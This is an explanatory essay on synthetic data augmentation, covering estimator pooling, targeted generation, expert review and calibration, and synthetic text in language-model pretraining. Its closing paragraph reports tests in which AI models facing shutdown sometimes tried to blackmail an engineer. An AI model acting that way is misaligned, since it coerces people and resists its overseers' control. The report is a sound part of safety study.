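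A developer doesn't know b and has to estimate it. The obvious way is to compare the synthetic average with the real one, but the standard error of that difference is √(0.0024 + 0.00048), or 5.4 points. This equals the break-even error, as it would for any numbers of real and synthetic records. A generator at the break-even point is therefore off by only one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 real records, a developer would probably notice a generator that was off by 15 points but not one that was off by 6. An error of 6 points is realistic even for samples of real people, since Kawano and colleagues use it as the typical bias of a volunteer sample in their simulations.

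One way around this is to use data from other cells. The composite estimator that Kawano and colleagues review assumes the volunteers' bias is similar on average across areas, so it can estimate the bias from all areas together. A developer could likewise measure a generator's error in cells with many real records and assume it is of similar size in the scarce ones. The error may be larger in the scarce cells, though, because generators probably have the least information about the rarest groups.

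The weight can also depend on how well the two sources agree. A method called the power prior counts each volunteer as a fraction of a person. Salvatore and colleagues set the fraction to the p-value from a test of whether the volunteers and the random sample give the same results. Kawano and colleagues point out that this p-value averages only 0.5 when the two sources are perfectly compatible. With a large random sample, the p-value is close to zero, so the volunteers hardly count. Kawano's group proposes a smoother formula that averages about 0.9 when the sources agree.

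The calculation also changes if the generator has learned only from the 100 real records. If those people happen to say yes too often, the synthetic ones will too. If the generator reproduces the sample's rate exactly, the pooled estimate has a mean squared error of 0.0027, slightly worse than the 0.0024 from the real records alone, because the synthetic answers add random noise but no information. A statistician who mistook all 600 records for real people would calculate an error of 0.0004.

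Kulynych and colleagues warn against this mistake in clinical trials. Some researchers have proposed adding synthetic patients to trials that recruited too few real ones. If they analyze the combined data with standard formulas, the confidence intervals may be too narrow and the trial may find effects that don't exist. A safer method, prediction-powered inference, uses cases with real outcomes to measure and correct a model's errors. It works for averages and some regressions, but mostly when a model fills in missing answers for real people rather than inventing whole patients.

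A classifier that learns a single probability for B faces the same trade-off as the survey estimate. A model with more inputs may be less vulnerable if it only has to rank cases, because a generator can reproduce the patterns within B even when it gets B's overall rate wrong.

### Where to add records

So far, the developer has known that B needs more records. In practice, the gaps may be hard to see, and a generator may offer far more candidates than the developer can use. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, propose a rule for choosing among them. Divide the possible inputs into small regions. If a region has c real records, t synthetic ones and an importance of r, its contribution to the model's error is roughly r/(c + t). For a fixed total number of synthetic records, the lowest overall error comes from setting

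t = √(r/λ) − c,

or zero where this is negative. The number λ is chosen so that the amounts add up to the total. At this point, moving a synthetic record from one region to another would not reduce the error.

A region's importance is the product of three scores, which measure how close the region is to the model's decision boundary, how uncertain the model is there, and how closely the candidate synthetic records resemble real data.

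If a group's importance is its share of the population, the number of synthetic records to add for it is the total given by Rolf and colleagues' square-root rule, minus the records it already has. In the running example, A has 900 records, so B should have 900 × √(0.4/0.6), or 735. B already has 100, so the first 635 synthetic records should all be for B, and after that both groups should receive some.

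The method stops adding records when the gain from one more, r/((c + t)(c + t + 1)), is too small. For B, the 501st synthetic record adds about 1/36 as much as the first.

This formula treats a synthetic record as equal to a real one. Filtering by the resemblance score removes odd-looking candidates, but a biased generator can still produce records that each look realistic yet are wrong as a set. If the generator's rate for B is off by 10 points and all records count equally, the best number to add is 14, not 635.

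Moturu and colleagues tested the rule on three small classification tasks. The table compares the rule with training on real data alone and with choosing the same number of candidates at random.

| Task | Real data only | Random candidates | LiBaGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial crescent-shaped classes | 88.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 80.4% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

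Most of the improvement came from adding candidates, regardless of how they were chosen. On both image tasks, choosing them deliberately rather than at random added half a point or less, well within the variation between runs. The candidates for the handwriting task also included difficult real digits that the researchers had left out of the training data, so that result only partly reflects the effect of synthetic records.

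Another approach is conditional synthesis, in which the developer specifies a cell and the generator produces records only for that cell. An ordinary generator trained on the running example would produce nine A records for every B record, so the developer would have to generate 5,000 records to get 500 from B. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe one conditional method, Tian and Shen's CoDSA, which directs a generator, such as a diffusion model, to poorly covered regions or to regions the user specifies. Its theory relates the expected benefit to the number of synthetic records and how the developer divides them among regions. The generator can learn from the whole data set, so the A records may help it produce realistic B records where the two groups are alike.

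The scarcest regions aren't always the best targets, because a generator may handle the most unusual records badly. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, BRIDGE, on about 10,000 unlabelled photographs in which some kinds of object were much rarer than others. While a network trained on the photographs, BRIDGE measured how isolated each one was in the network's internal representation. At each of several stages, it chose 500 photographs from moderately sparse regions, excluding the most isolated 1%. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator trained on outside data, then made five variants of each chosen photograph. The table gives the network's average accuracy on seven classification tasks.

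| Generated images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Variants of randomly chosen photographs | 35.5% |
| Variants of the most isolated photographs | 34.3% |
| Variants from moderately sparse regions | 42.3% |

Adding images without steering was worse than adding none, even though the larger data set gave the network about 1.5 times as many training steps. But it isn't clear why steering helped. Results were almost as good when the method could choose from nearly the whole range of photographs, provided it still left out the extremes. The method also avoided photographs that were too similar to one another, so variety may have mattered as much as scarcity.

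### Failures in data-scarce domains

Synthetic data are most tempting where real data are hard to collect. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) concerns a robotic system that looks for injured people after a disaster. The researchers had 362 photographs of 211 actors and medical mannequins made up to look wounded. A four-hour session typically yielded 8 to 16 usable photographs, but the generators they ran themselves could each make at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours of processing on a single chip.

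They tried seven ways of generating images on five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding or head injuries, and expanded every class to 2,000 training images. They compared the results with AugMix, which randomly alters existing photographs without a generative model. When they trained the whole classifier, the synthetic images did better than AugMix in 17 of the 35 combinations and worse in 18. The differences ranged from a gain of 33 percentage points to a loss of 27. The test sets were small, so individual results are unreliable, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

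One image generator often copied its training photographs or produced a blurry average of them. Others produced anatomically impossible bodies or scenes unrelated to the injury. The least obvious problem was that many convincing images were too easy to classify, so they would teach a classifier little about the cases it gets wrong. They showed clean, well-lit wounds from a good angle, while the real photographs included dirt, shadows and awkward viewpoints. Zhang and colleagues chose about 50 of the best images from each of five methods and gave them to classifiers trained without synthetic data. Recall, the share of cases in each class that the classifiers identified correctly, was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on comparable real ones.

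Average recall fell when synthetic images greatly outnumbered real ones. For OpenAI's image generator, it was 59.3% with two synthetic images per real one and 51.2% with ten. For a method that used real photographs as references, it fell from 62.1% with one synthetic image per real one to 58.0% with ten. A third method peaked at five to one. The pooling calculation predicts a decline at high ratios when generator error is large, though the best ratio differed between methods.

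Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on images of industrial welds, starting with 500 real images per class. AugMix reached 80.5% recall, while the five generative methods reached 75.4% to 77.8%. Extreme scarcity was therefore not the only cause of the failures. The researchers used standard settings for each generator, and careful tuning or newer models might do better.

### Testing prediction 3: what fills the gap

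The third prediction was that synthetic records in an empty cell help to the extent that the outside information behind them is right. Laitenberger and colleagues came close to testing this by restoring real photographs they had withheld from the training data. The network scored 40.7% with the real photographs and 41.5% with the same number of images from Stable Diffusion 3 instead. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the generated images were about as useful as the real ones.

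Correcting the proportions did not cause the improvement. In a separate experiment, the network scored 31.1% on a data set with balanced classes and 31.2% on an unbalanced one of the same expected size. Adding generated images to the unbalanced set raised the score to 42.3%.

The score depended heavily on the choice of image generator. With FLUX, another generator, it was 35.0%, lower than with no added images. A method that trained its own generator on the small, skewed data set scored 11.3%. That fits the distinction between internal and external sources, but it's weak evidence, because the method also trained the generator and the network together, which may have caused the low score.

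The results on trauma images show that an external source isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's generator was trained on a vast range of pictures, but it did worse than AugMix on four of the five tasks when Zhang and colleagues trained the whole classifier. Stable Diffusion 3 was probably trained on many images like the everyday photographs in Laitenberger and colleagues' study, whereas pictures of wounded people in disaster conditions are much rarer.

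Together, these results support the prediction for scarce cells. But none of the experiments started with an empty cell, where the developer would have no real records to imitate or to compare with the synthetic ones. They also didn't vary the accuracy of the outside information while keeping everything else the same.

### Testing prediction 4: wrong records inside a cell

The first half of the fourth prediction was that the right proportions don't fix wrong records inside a cell. The weld experiment is a useful test of this because AugMix and the generators all produced 2,000 images per class, so the proportions were identical. Recall still varied by five percentage points, and that difference must have come from the images themselves. On the trauma tasks, where the classes were also equal in size, the differences were far larger.

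In these experiments, however, the generator introduced the faults. In the survey version of the problem, the real records already misrepresent their group, like those from the clinic's mailing list. To test this case directly, researchers would train a generator on such a sample, use its output to balance the data, and measure accuracy on a representative sample of the group. Kulynych and colleagues argue that the bias would remain and might grow, but they didn't run this experiment.

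When the real records are sound, internal generators can help more than survey theory predicts. Synthetic records that only imitate the original 100 are useless for estimating B's rate, but in Ma and colleagues' simulations they still helped a little in training a classifier. SMOTE improved accuracy by two points over reweighting without adding any information, because a classifier has to make predictions for people who fall between those in its training data.

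## What domain experts add and how well they do it

Experts can immediately spot many faults in synthetic records, such as anatomically impossible bodies, and can also serve as an external source of information. But they make errors too, so a developer has to choose which decisions to give them.

### Four jobs for an expert

Each job in expert-steered augmentation has a counterpart in survey work.

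| Expert's job | Example | Survey counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Name the variables and cells that matter | Blood glucose, but not the type of phone | Choosing the weighting variables |
| State proportions or amounts | 40% of future patients will come from B | Supplying the control totals |
| Set constraints | No obese patient with a body mass index under 18 | Checking questionnaires for contradictions |
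| Accept, edit or reject records | Correct a blood pressure that doesn't fit | A second round of selection |

Naming cells and stating amounts change the mix of the data. Constraints and reviews change the records inside each cell, which reweighting can't do.

A constraint is safest when it follows from a definition. Doctors define obesity by body mass index, so the rule in the table removes only errors. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, also object to generated patients with high cholesterol and unusually low blood pressure, but some real people have that combination, and a ban would remove them from the data. An expert could instead limit how often it occurs, but would then have to state a proportion.

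### The study of 35 healthcare workers

Bhattacharya's team turned its 2024 proposal into a working web application and tested it on 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other healthcare workers, such as paramedics and medical researchers. It recruited them through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and screened them for knowledge of diabetes, but didn't check their credentials itself. Fifteen of the 35 had three years or less of experience with diabetic patients.

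The application contained 4,303 patient records, a model that predicted type 2 diabetes with 93% accuracy, and a generator called CTGAN. CTGAN uses two neural networks, one that produces artificial records and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Because CTGAN learned only from the 4,303 records, any outside information had to come from the participants.

Participants had up to 30 minutes to find scarce categories, request new records, correct or delete them, and retrain the model, and they could repeat these steps as often as they liked. They were told to maximise the representation rate and coverage scores without lowering accuracy or data quality.

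Of the 35 participants, 24 raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and the other 11 left it unchanged. Thirty-one participants improved the representation scores, raising representation rate by about 4% and coverage by about 6%. Nobody made accuracy or representation worse, perhaps because the application displayed the new accuracy after each retraining and participants could try again.

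For comparison, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran an automated search that maximised the representation scores without an expert. It raised accuracy by 0.86%, to 93.8%. They report that the participants' average was 1.3% higher than that, but that lead applies only to the 24 who improved, whose average gain was 2.1%. Across all 35, the average gain is 24/35 × 2.1%, or 1.4%, about 0.6% more than the search achieved.

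Even this smaller lead may not come from medical knowledge. Participants could monitor accuracy and keep their best attempt, whereas the search didn't use accuracy. No group without medical training used the same application, so the study doesn't show how much of the lead came from expertise rather than trial and error.

The best evidence that expertise helped is which values participants edited. Those who raised the model's accuracy made about as many edits as the others, but over 28% more edits to diagnostic measures, such as glucose and cholesterol. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that CTGAN made more mistakes in those values and that correcting them improved the model. But neither physicians nor the most experienced participants achieved significantly higher accuracy than the rest, though the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference.

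Profession affected which records people requested. Physicians spread their requests over all types of variables and achieved the highest representation rates. Nurses focused less on diagnostic measures, and the other workers focused less on lifestyle. Developers may therefore get a different data set depending on which profession they consult.

Participants got poor data when they asked for more new records than the selected segment already held. Adding 500 records to the 100 from group B would be such a request. The original model's accuracy dropped on the new records, and these batches contained many outliers and abnormal values, which took more work to correct. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the records were bad, since a model should also struggle with realistic examples of a group it has rarely seen. Some participants generated more than 50,000 records, far too many to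 check in half an hour.

The overall data-quality score fell after the participants' work. The score penalises problems such as outliers, duplicates and correlated variables, but doesn't measure representation. The data had fewer outliers, but the variables were more strongly correlated. Bhattacharya and colleagues think participants restored real clinical associations. One participant, for example, objected to patients with a very low body mass index and very high blood pressure. But the correlations would also have risen if participants had replaced unusual patients with typical ones. Only a comparison with a representative sample of patients could show which happened, and the study didn't include one.

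The most important missing result is accuracy in the scarce groups. The application showed participants how well the model did in each category, but Bhattacharya and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the large groups. For example, if accuracy rose from 94% to 97% in A and fell from 84% to 77% in B, overall accuracy on test data with the 900/100 mix would still rise from 93% to 95%.

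The higher representation scores don't fill this gap, because they measure how equal the numbers are across all categories. Some participants objected that balancing every category was unrealistic and asked to choose the ones that mattered, which is also the advice in survey theory.

### Checklists for skin-disease images

Reviewing records one by one is slow. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had dermatologists write rules that a language model could apply. For each of 20 skin conditions, a checklist described five visible features: location, type of lesion, shape or size, colour and texture. The lupus checklist includes a butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks.

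An image generator then altered real photographs to show a different condition on the same part of the body, making two versions each time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, marked which features each version had. The researchers used its marks for 1,024 pairs to train the generator to favour versions with more of the right features.

Finally, they trained classifiers on 3,100 real photographs and as many generated ones, and tested them on another 3,100 real photographs. The table shows accuracy for a small classifier, ResNet18, and a larger one, DINOv2.

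| Training images | ResNet18 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.3% | 49.9% |
| Real and generated from text, no feedback | 25.6% | 47.7% |
| Real and altered photographs, no feedback | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| The same, with one-sentence checklists | 32.8% | 51.2% |
| The same, with five-feature checklists | 38.3% | 55.0% |
| The same, with nine-feature checklists | 39.4% | 55.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the detail in the checklists. For ResNet18, one-sentence checklists improved the result by 1.4 percentage points over no feedback, while five-feature checklists improved it by 6.9. Going from five features to nine added only one more point. DINOv2 shows a similar pattern, but its one-sentence result may be a copying error, because it matches the result for a different training method on all four reported measures. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with MedGemma, a smaller medical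 model, ResNet18's result fell by only 1.4 points. The content of the checklists therefore seems to matter more than which model applies them.

Feedback helped more when real photographs were scarce. With only 310 real photographs plus altered ones, DINOv2 reached 30.1% without feedback and 37.4% with it, a gain of 7.3 points. With all 3,100 real photographs, the gain was 4.3 points. This fits the third prediction, because the checklists added correct outside information about each disease.

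Medical experts examined 200 of the generated images and found at least three of the five features in only 55.5%, up from 18.5% without feedback. Classifiers trained only on generated images did worse than those trained on real ones, and adding generated images worked best when they made up less than half of each training batch.

Wang and colleagues chose a photograph collection with a wide range of skin tones, but they don't report accuracy by skin tone. They mention that GPT-4o could have difficulty with colours on darker skin, such as the purple or dark brown patches of psoriasis. If a data set has few photographs of dark skin, the automated check may therefore be least reliable for the images the developer most needs.

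### Which records experts accept

Some populations have almost no data for a generator to learn from. Sylvia (2025), in *RLEF-DataGen*, puts the African share of clinical AI data sets at under 3% and proposes filling the gap with synthetic patient records. Clinicians in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi, would judge the records, and the generator would learn from their judgements. As of June 2025, the project had planned a one-month pilot but had no results.

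Sylvia estimates that a clinician needs about 30 seconds to say whether a record is real or synthetic, one minute to choose the more realistic of two, and three minutes to explain what is wrong with a record.

The quickest question to ask experts, whether a human wrote a record, may not be very informative. In *Patient-Zero* (2025), senior physicians read real patient records and synthetic ones from a new generator. They judged 75% of the real records and 60.7% of the synthetic ones to be human-written. If a developer mixed equal numbers of both and kept only the records that the physicians judged human-written, the share of real records would rise from 50% to just 55%.

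The physicians' mistakes also followed a pattern. They tended to accept complete, logically ordered records as real and to label messy or incomplete ones as AI-generated, including a quarter of the real records. A developer who filtered data this way would train a model on tidier records than it will later have to handle.

An expert's review can therefore introduce the same kind of bias as nonresponse in a survey. Suppose a perfect generator produces 500 records for group B, 300 of them with a yes answer. The expert accepts all 300 but rejects half of the other 200 because they seem odd. The share of yes answers is then 75% among the accepted records instead of 60%. Adding the 100 real records brings B's rate to 72%, which raises the estimate for the whole population from 42% to 47%. To detect this bias, a developer can slip real records into the review and look at which ones the expert rejects.

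### How accurately experts state proportions

A developer who has no census may have to ask an expert for the proportions. Two surveys of clinicians suggest how large the experts' errors can be. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, described typical patients to 553 US primary care practitioners and asked how likely each patient was to have a disease. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put similar questions to 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The table compares the median estimates they gave before any test result with the published evidence.

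| Condition | US evidence | US answer | Istanbul evidence | Istanbul answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | – | – | 0.01% | 5% |
| Colorectal cancer | – | – | 0.06% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 10% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–1% | 40% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | – | – |
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| COVID-19 | – | – | 45–56% | 80% |

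The cancer questions are the most relevant here. They concern people without symptoms, so the correct answer is close to a population share. The answers to the other questions depend on the symptoms described.

Doctors overestimated every condition, and the relative error was largest for the rarest. The Istanbul physicians' answer for cervical cancer was 500 times too high, while their answer for COVID-19 was less than twice the evidence-based figure. Ataç and colleagues attribute the smaller error for COVID-19 to up-to-date guidance from the health ministry. Specialists did only slightly better than general practitioners, with a median answer for cervical cancer of 4% compared with 6%. Larger errors for rarer conditions are a problem for data augmentation, because developers mostly need help with rare cells.

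The doctors also disagreed widely. The middle half of the US answers ranged from 1% to 10% for breast cancer and from 10% to 50% for urinary tract infection. Averaging the answers can reduce this scatter, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. However, more than half of the US practitioners were still in training, and a quick questionnaire may not bring out an expert's best judgement.

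Experts are better at ranking how common things are than at estimating percentages. In *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, trainee doctors estimated how common 24 diseases were. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the true figures, and third-year trainees did no better than first-year ones. A developer can therefore trust an expert's ranking of cells by rarity more than the expert's percentages.

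Experts also do better with what they have seen themselves. *Species Distribution Modeling with Expert Elicitation and Bayesian Calibration* (2022) cites several earlier studies with this finding. In that study, experts on fish spawning drew the borders of the sea areas they could assess, and the researchers treated everything outside as missing. Similarly, a developer could let a clinician in Lagos leave the cells for rural patients blank.

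Cooke's Classical Model, a standard method for questioning experts, tests them before relying on their answers. Experts answer the questions of interest as well as test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, they usually give a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 such studies and found that 75.1% of the 453 experts failed the usual test of calibration at the 5% level.

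That figure may be too harsh, because one surprise can make an expert wrong on several related questions at once. If the questions counted as only half as many independent ones, 52.5% would still fail.

Combining experts' answers works better if they state ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed the judgements of 530 experts. Merging the experts' full distributions and taking the median improved predictions by 46% compared with combining their individual best guesses. Giving more weight to the experts who had done well on test questions increased the improvement to 65%. But the weights shouldn't be too concentrated. In Calleo's simulations, weights in proportion to test performance cut the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual optimised version, which relies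 almost entirely on one or two experts, improved little or not at all on equal weights.

Developers could use the same approach by testing experts on cells whose shares the developers already know, such as the mix of topics in a language with plenty of user requests.

### Testing prediction 5: errors in stated totals

The fifth prediction was that errors in the stated totals would affect the result, especially when a model is too simple to learn each group's pattern. If experts put B's share of the population at 60% when it is really 40%, a model that predicts one probability for everyone would predict 48% instead of 42%, while a model with separate probabilities for A and B would be unaffected.

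A flexible model has no such protection if the experts misjudge how common a label is within a group. Suppose a developer generates records of 45-year-old women and sets the breast cancer rate at 5%, the US practitioners' median answer, when the true rate is 0.25%. The odds of cancer in the data are then 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 399, which is 21 times too high. If the records are otherwise accurate, a model trained on them will overstate every woman's odds by the same factor. For a woman with a positive mammogram whose true probability of cancer is 5%, the model would predict 53%.

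Doctors seem to make much the same error when they estimate probabilities in their heads. US practitioners' median estimate of the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, while the evidence supports 3% to 9%. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimates to the probabilities practitioners assumed before the test result.

The model would still rank the women correctly, so a ranking score such as AUROC would miss the error.

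There is strong evidence that experts' percentages can be badly wrong, but the effect on trained models has only been calculated. Neither Bhattacharya and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied the stated proportions while keeping the records the same. A developer can do this without knowing the true proportions. For example, if experts put B's share between 30% and 50%, the estimate for the population lies between 39% and 45%. Training one model at each end of the range would show whether the uncertainty matters for the task.

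### What an hour of expert time buys

At Sylvia's estimate of three minutes each, a detailed review of 500 synthetic records takes 25 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the generator's error. When the aim is to estimate B's rate of yes answers, halving the error from 10 points to 5 makes the 500 records worth 81 real ones instead of 23. A review that achieved this would add the equivalent of 58 real records, each taking about 26 minutes of expert time. If a clinic could recruit a real patient from B with less effort than that, recruiting would be the better use of the time.

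Experts can influence far more records by writing rules. Comparing Wang and colleagues' 1,024 pairs by hand would have taken about 17 hours and would have had to be repeated for every new version of the generator, whereas the checklists are reusable. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train clinical language models, four clinicians read sample questions from a generator and rewrote the prompts that produced them. Their experience included global health, humanitarian response, paediatrics and surgery. Experts who write general principles for a chatbot's conduct have similarly broad influence.

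A mistake in a shared rule also spreads to every record, so experts still need to review some records individually. Checking 60 randomly chosen records takes three hours. If a fault affects 5% of the data, that sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example, although the expert still has to recognise it.

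## Synthetic data in the training of frontier language models

Developers of large language models add synthetic text at several stages of training, and a cell means something different at each stage.

| Stage | What the model learns | What may be scarce | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To predict the next token in a huge body of text | A language or technical field | Rewritten web pages, textbook chapters |
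| Fine-tuning | To carry out requests | A kind of task | Requests with good answers |
| Training on conduct | To behave well | A kind of situation | Conversations, stories and essays about hard choices |

### Rewritten web pages and generated textbooks

Synthetic examples had already proved useful in fine-tuning, where natural examples of a task can be hard to find. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic text also helps in pretraining, for which the web supplies far more material. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

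A generator with 7 billion parameters produced two kinds of text: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. The researchers mixed each kind with ordinary web text, trained models on the mixtures, and measured the models' loss on a varied collection of other English text. The table compares the results with those from web text alone.

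| Synthetic text | One-third synthetic | Two-thirds synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | Better | Better | About the same |
| Textbook chapters | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse | Much worse |

With plenty of training data, a model whose training text was one-third rewritten pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than one trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. High shares worked less well for larger models. The largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model.

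Models trained on web text alone didn't do best, although survey theory would favour that text because it most resembled the target. It had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the test text. Models may learn more per token from clear pages than from messy ones. Coverage also mattered. Loss was higher on some words that were common in the test text but rare or missing in the training text, and no single source covered all of those words.

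Part of the gain may have come from cleaning the text rather than filling gaps. The web text was unfiltered, and Kang and colleagues compare rewriting it to aggressive filtering. A developer who already discards poor pages might gain less.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) found a much higher best share of synthetic text than Kang and colleagues did. Models scored 16.8 when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the mixture, compared with 13.8 for web text alone. Every share from 10% to 90% was better than none, and chance differences between runs were under half a point. The two studies may disagree because Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, which probably rewards training on ordinary text, whereas the later study used test scores.

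The 2026 study found that structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrases, which also seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' results for textbooks. But the generators in the 2026 study took their facts from the documents they rewrote, while Kang and colleagues' textbook generator started from a topic and had to supply the facts itself. If that explains the difference, the textbook format did no harm and the weak point was the generator's own knowledge.

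Neither study found much benefit from large generators. Kang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond about 8 billion parameters, and the 2026 study found almost none beyond 1 billion for most kinds of rewriting. This may be because a generator that only rephrases a page needs to write well but doesn't need to know much about the subject. For a scarce technical field, rewriting can therefore present the few available facts in many forms, but it can't supply the missing ones. The 2026 study also found that original web text was still necessary for common sense and variety of language.

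### A language with little text

Kang and colleagues worked only in English, so their results may not hold for a language such as Hausa. A developer working in Hausa would probably have to combine synthetic text with repetition of the real text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes one way to do this. A generator rewrites each real document several times as a Wikipedia article. Training then draws on two streams, one containing only the real documents and the other containing both the real documents and their rewrites. The developer separately sets the share of each batch that comes from the second stream and the number of times the model goes through the first.

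These settings conflict when real text is scarce. Suppose, as before, that a developer has 1 billion tokens of Hausa and wants 10 billion in the training run. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, ten passes over the real text are worth about 7.8 billion new tokens. With 30% synthetic text, the model would train on 3 billion synthetic tokens and seven passes over the real text, which are worth 6 billion. To beat plain repetition, each synthetic token would have to be worth at least 0.6 of a new real one. With 60% synthetic text, four passes would be enough, but each synthetic token would have to be worth nearly 0.7.

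Whether synthetic Hausa is that good depends on the generator. A small model can rewrite English well because it was trained on a lot of English. Its training data has the same shortage of Hausa that the developer is trying to fix, so the finding that 1 billion parameters are enough may not apply to Hausa.

Translation from English is the obvious alternative, and it brings in outside information. A model could learn the symptoms of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, from translated medical pages. But translated questions about childbirth would still be the questions that English speakers ask, and might be written for people who have a hospital nearby or can get drugs that a clinic in northern Nigeria doesn't stock. A Hausa-speaking midwife could spot this, but an automatic grammar check would not.

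### What general models have learned about groups of people

A developer could also ask a general language model to supply the missing records for group B. The model was trained on far more than the 1,000 records in the running example, so it counts as an external source, but it may have learned little about B. Researchers can test this directly by putting the same survey questions to a model and to real people.

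*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reviews 27 reports that compare models with people. In one, Chapekis and colleagues simulated the answers to nearly 300 questions from recent Pew surveys. The simulated share of people giving each answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average. Before weighting, the answers from online volunteers in Pew's 2016 experiment were off by 8.4 points, though on different questions. If a generator were off by 12 points on B's rate of yes answers, the earlier formula implies that its records would help less than 17 real ones, however many it produced.

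A population average can also be right when the estimate for every group is wrong. Suppose 42% of a population says yes, with a 30-point difference between groups A and B, but a generator gives both groups a 42% chance. The population estimate is exactly right, but the records don't contain the difference, so a classifier trained on them couldn't learn it.

Errors in the group rates can also cancel errors in the group proportions, as Hou and Wang show with a similar example. If a generator's rates are 10 points too high in both groups, and its records have the 900/100 mix, the overall estimate is 43%, only one point above the truth. Weighting the records to 60/40 corrects only the proportions, so the estimate rises to 52%, 10 points above the truth.

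Some early studies measured which groups a model represents best by comparing its survey answers with each group's. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found a serious problem with this method. Many of the 43 models it tested on 25 questions from a large US census survey tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. When the answers were shuffled, the models' choices were close to an even split on almost every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no.

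Such a model seems to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In the running example, a model that says yes half the time is closer to B, at 60%, than to A, at 30%, even though it has no information about either. Most of the models in the study were much weaker than today's, and the largest ones came closer to the census after fine-tuning. The study is now more useful as a warning about the measure than as evidence about current models.

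*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes two opposite errors in simulated answers. The answers can be too similar, which understates how much people differ, or they can exaggerate differences between groups and reproduce stereotypes. Both errors could occur at once. Hou and Wang report that telling a model to answer as a member of a group can reduce the variety of answers within that group. A classifier trained on such records would have few examples of the group's unusual members, just as it would if an expert had rejected those examples for looking odd.

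The errors tend to be larger where a developer most needs help. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with people in Egypt and the United States and found larger discrepancies for underrepresented groups and on culturally sensitive questions. In a 74-country comparison, also in Hou and Wang's review, models agreed with the human data on 77.8% of associations with demographic traits but only 48.1% of associations with cultural ones.

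More information about real people does make simulations of them more accurate. Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 US adults and tested the simulations on survey questions they had held back. Accuracy was 60.4% when the model had only each person's demographic traits and 72.8% when it also had an interview and other survey answers. When asked again, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The extra information closed much of the gap between 60.4% and 79.5%, but the researchers had it only because they had already interviewed and surveyed the people they were simulating.

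Models may be better at predicting how people's answers relate to each other than at predicting the answers themselves. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a model each of 500 people's ratings of up to 250 films and asked it to predict their ratings of 250 others. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.349 with the real ratings. But the simulated ratings contained useful patterns in which films appeal to the same people. When Fan and colleagues applied these patterns to people's real ratings of other films, the correlation rose to 0.516.

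That is encouraging for training, since a classifier learns patterns, but it doesn't always hold. Bisbee and colleagues simulated answers about how warmly Americans feel towards various groups. The averages were fairly close to the real ones, but 48% of the regression coefficients, which describe how answers vary with people's traits, differed significantly from those in the human data. A developer using a general model for group B would have to check the patterns the classifier needs.

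### Training on situations that a model rarely meets

In training data on conduct, the scarce cells are situations, such as an AI agent discovering that someone plans to shut it down. In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional versions of such situations. In one, the model finds in a company's emails that the engineer about to wipe it is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

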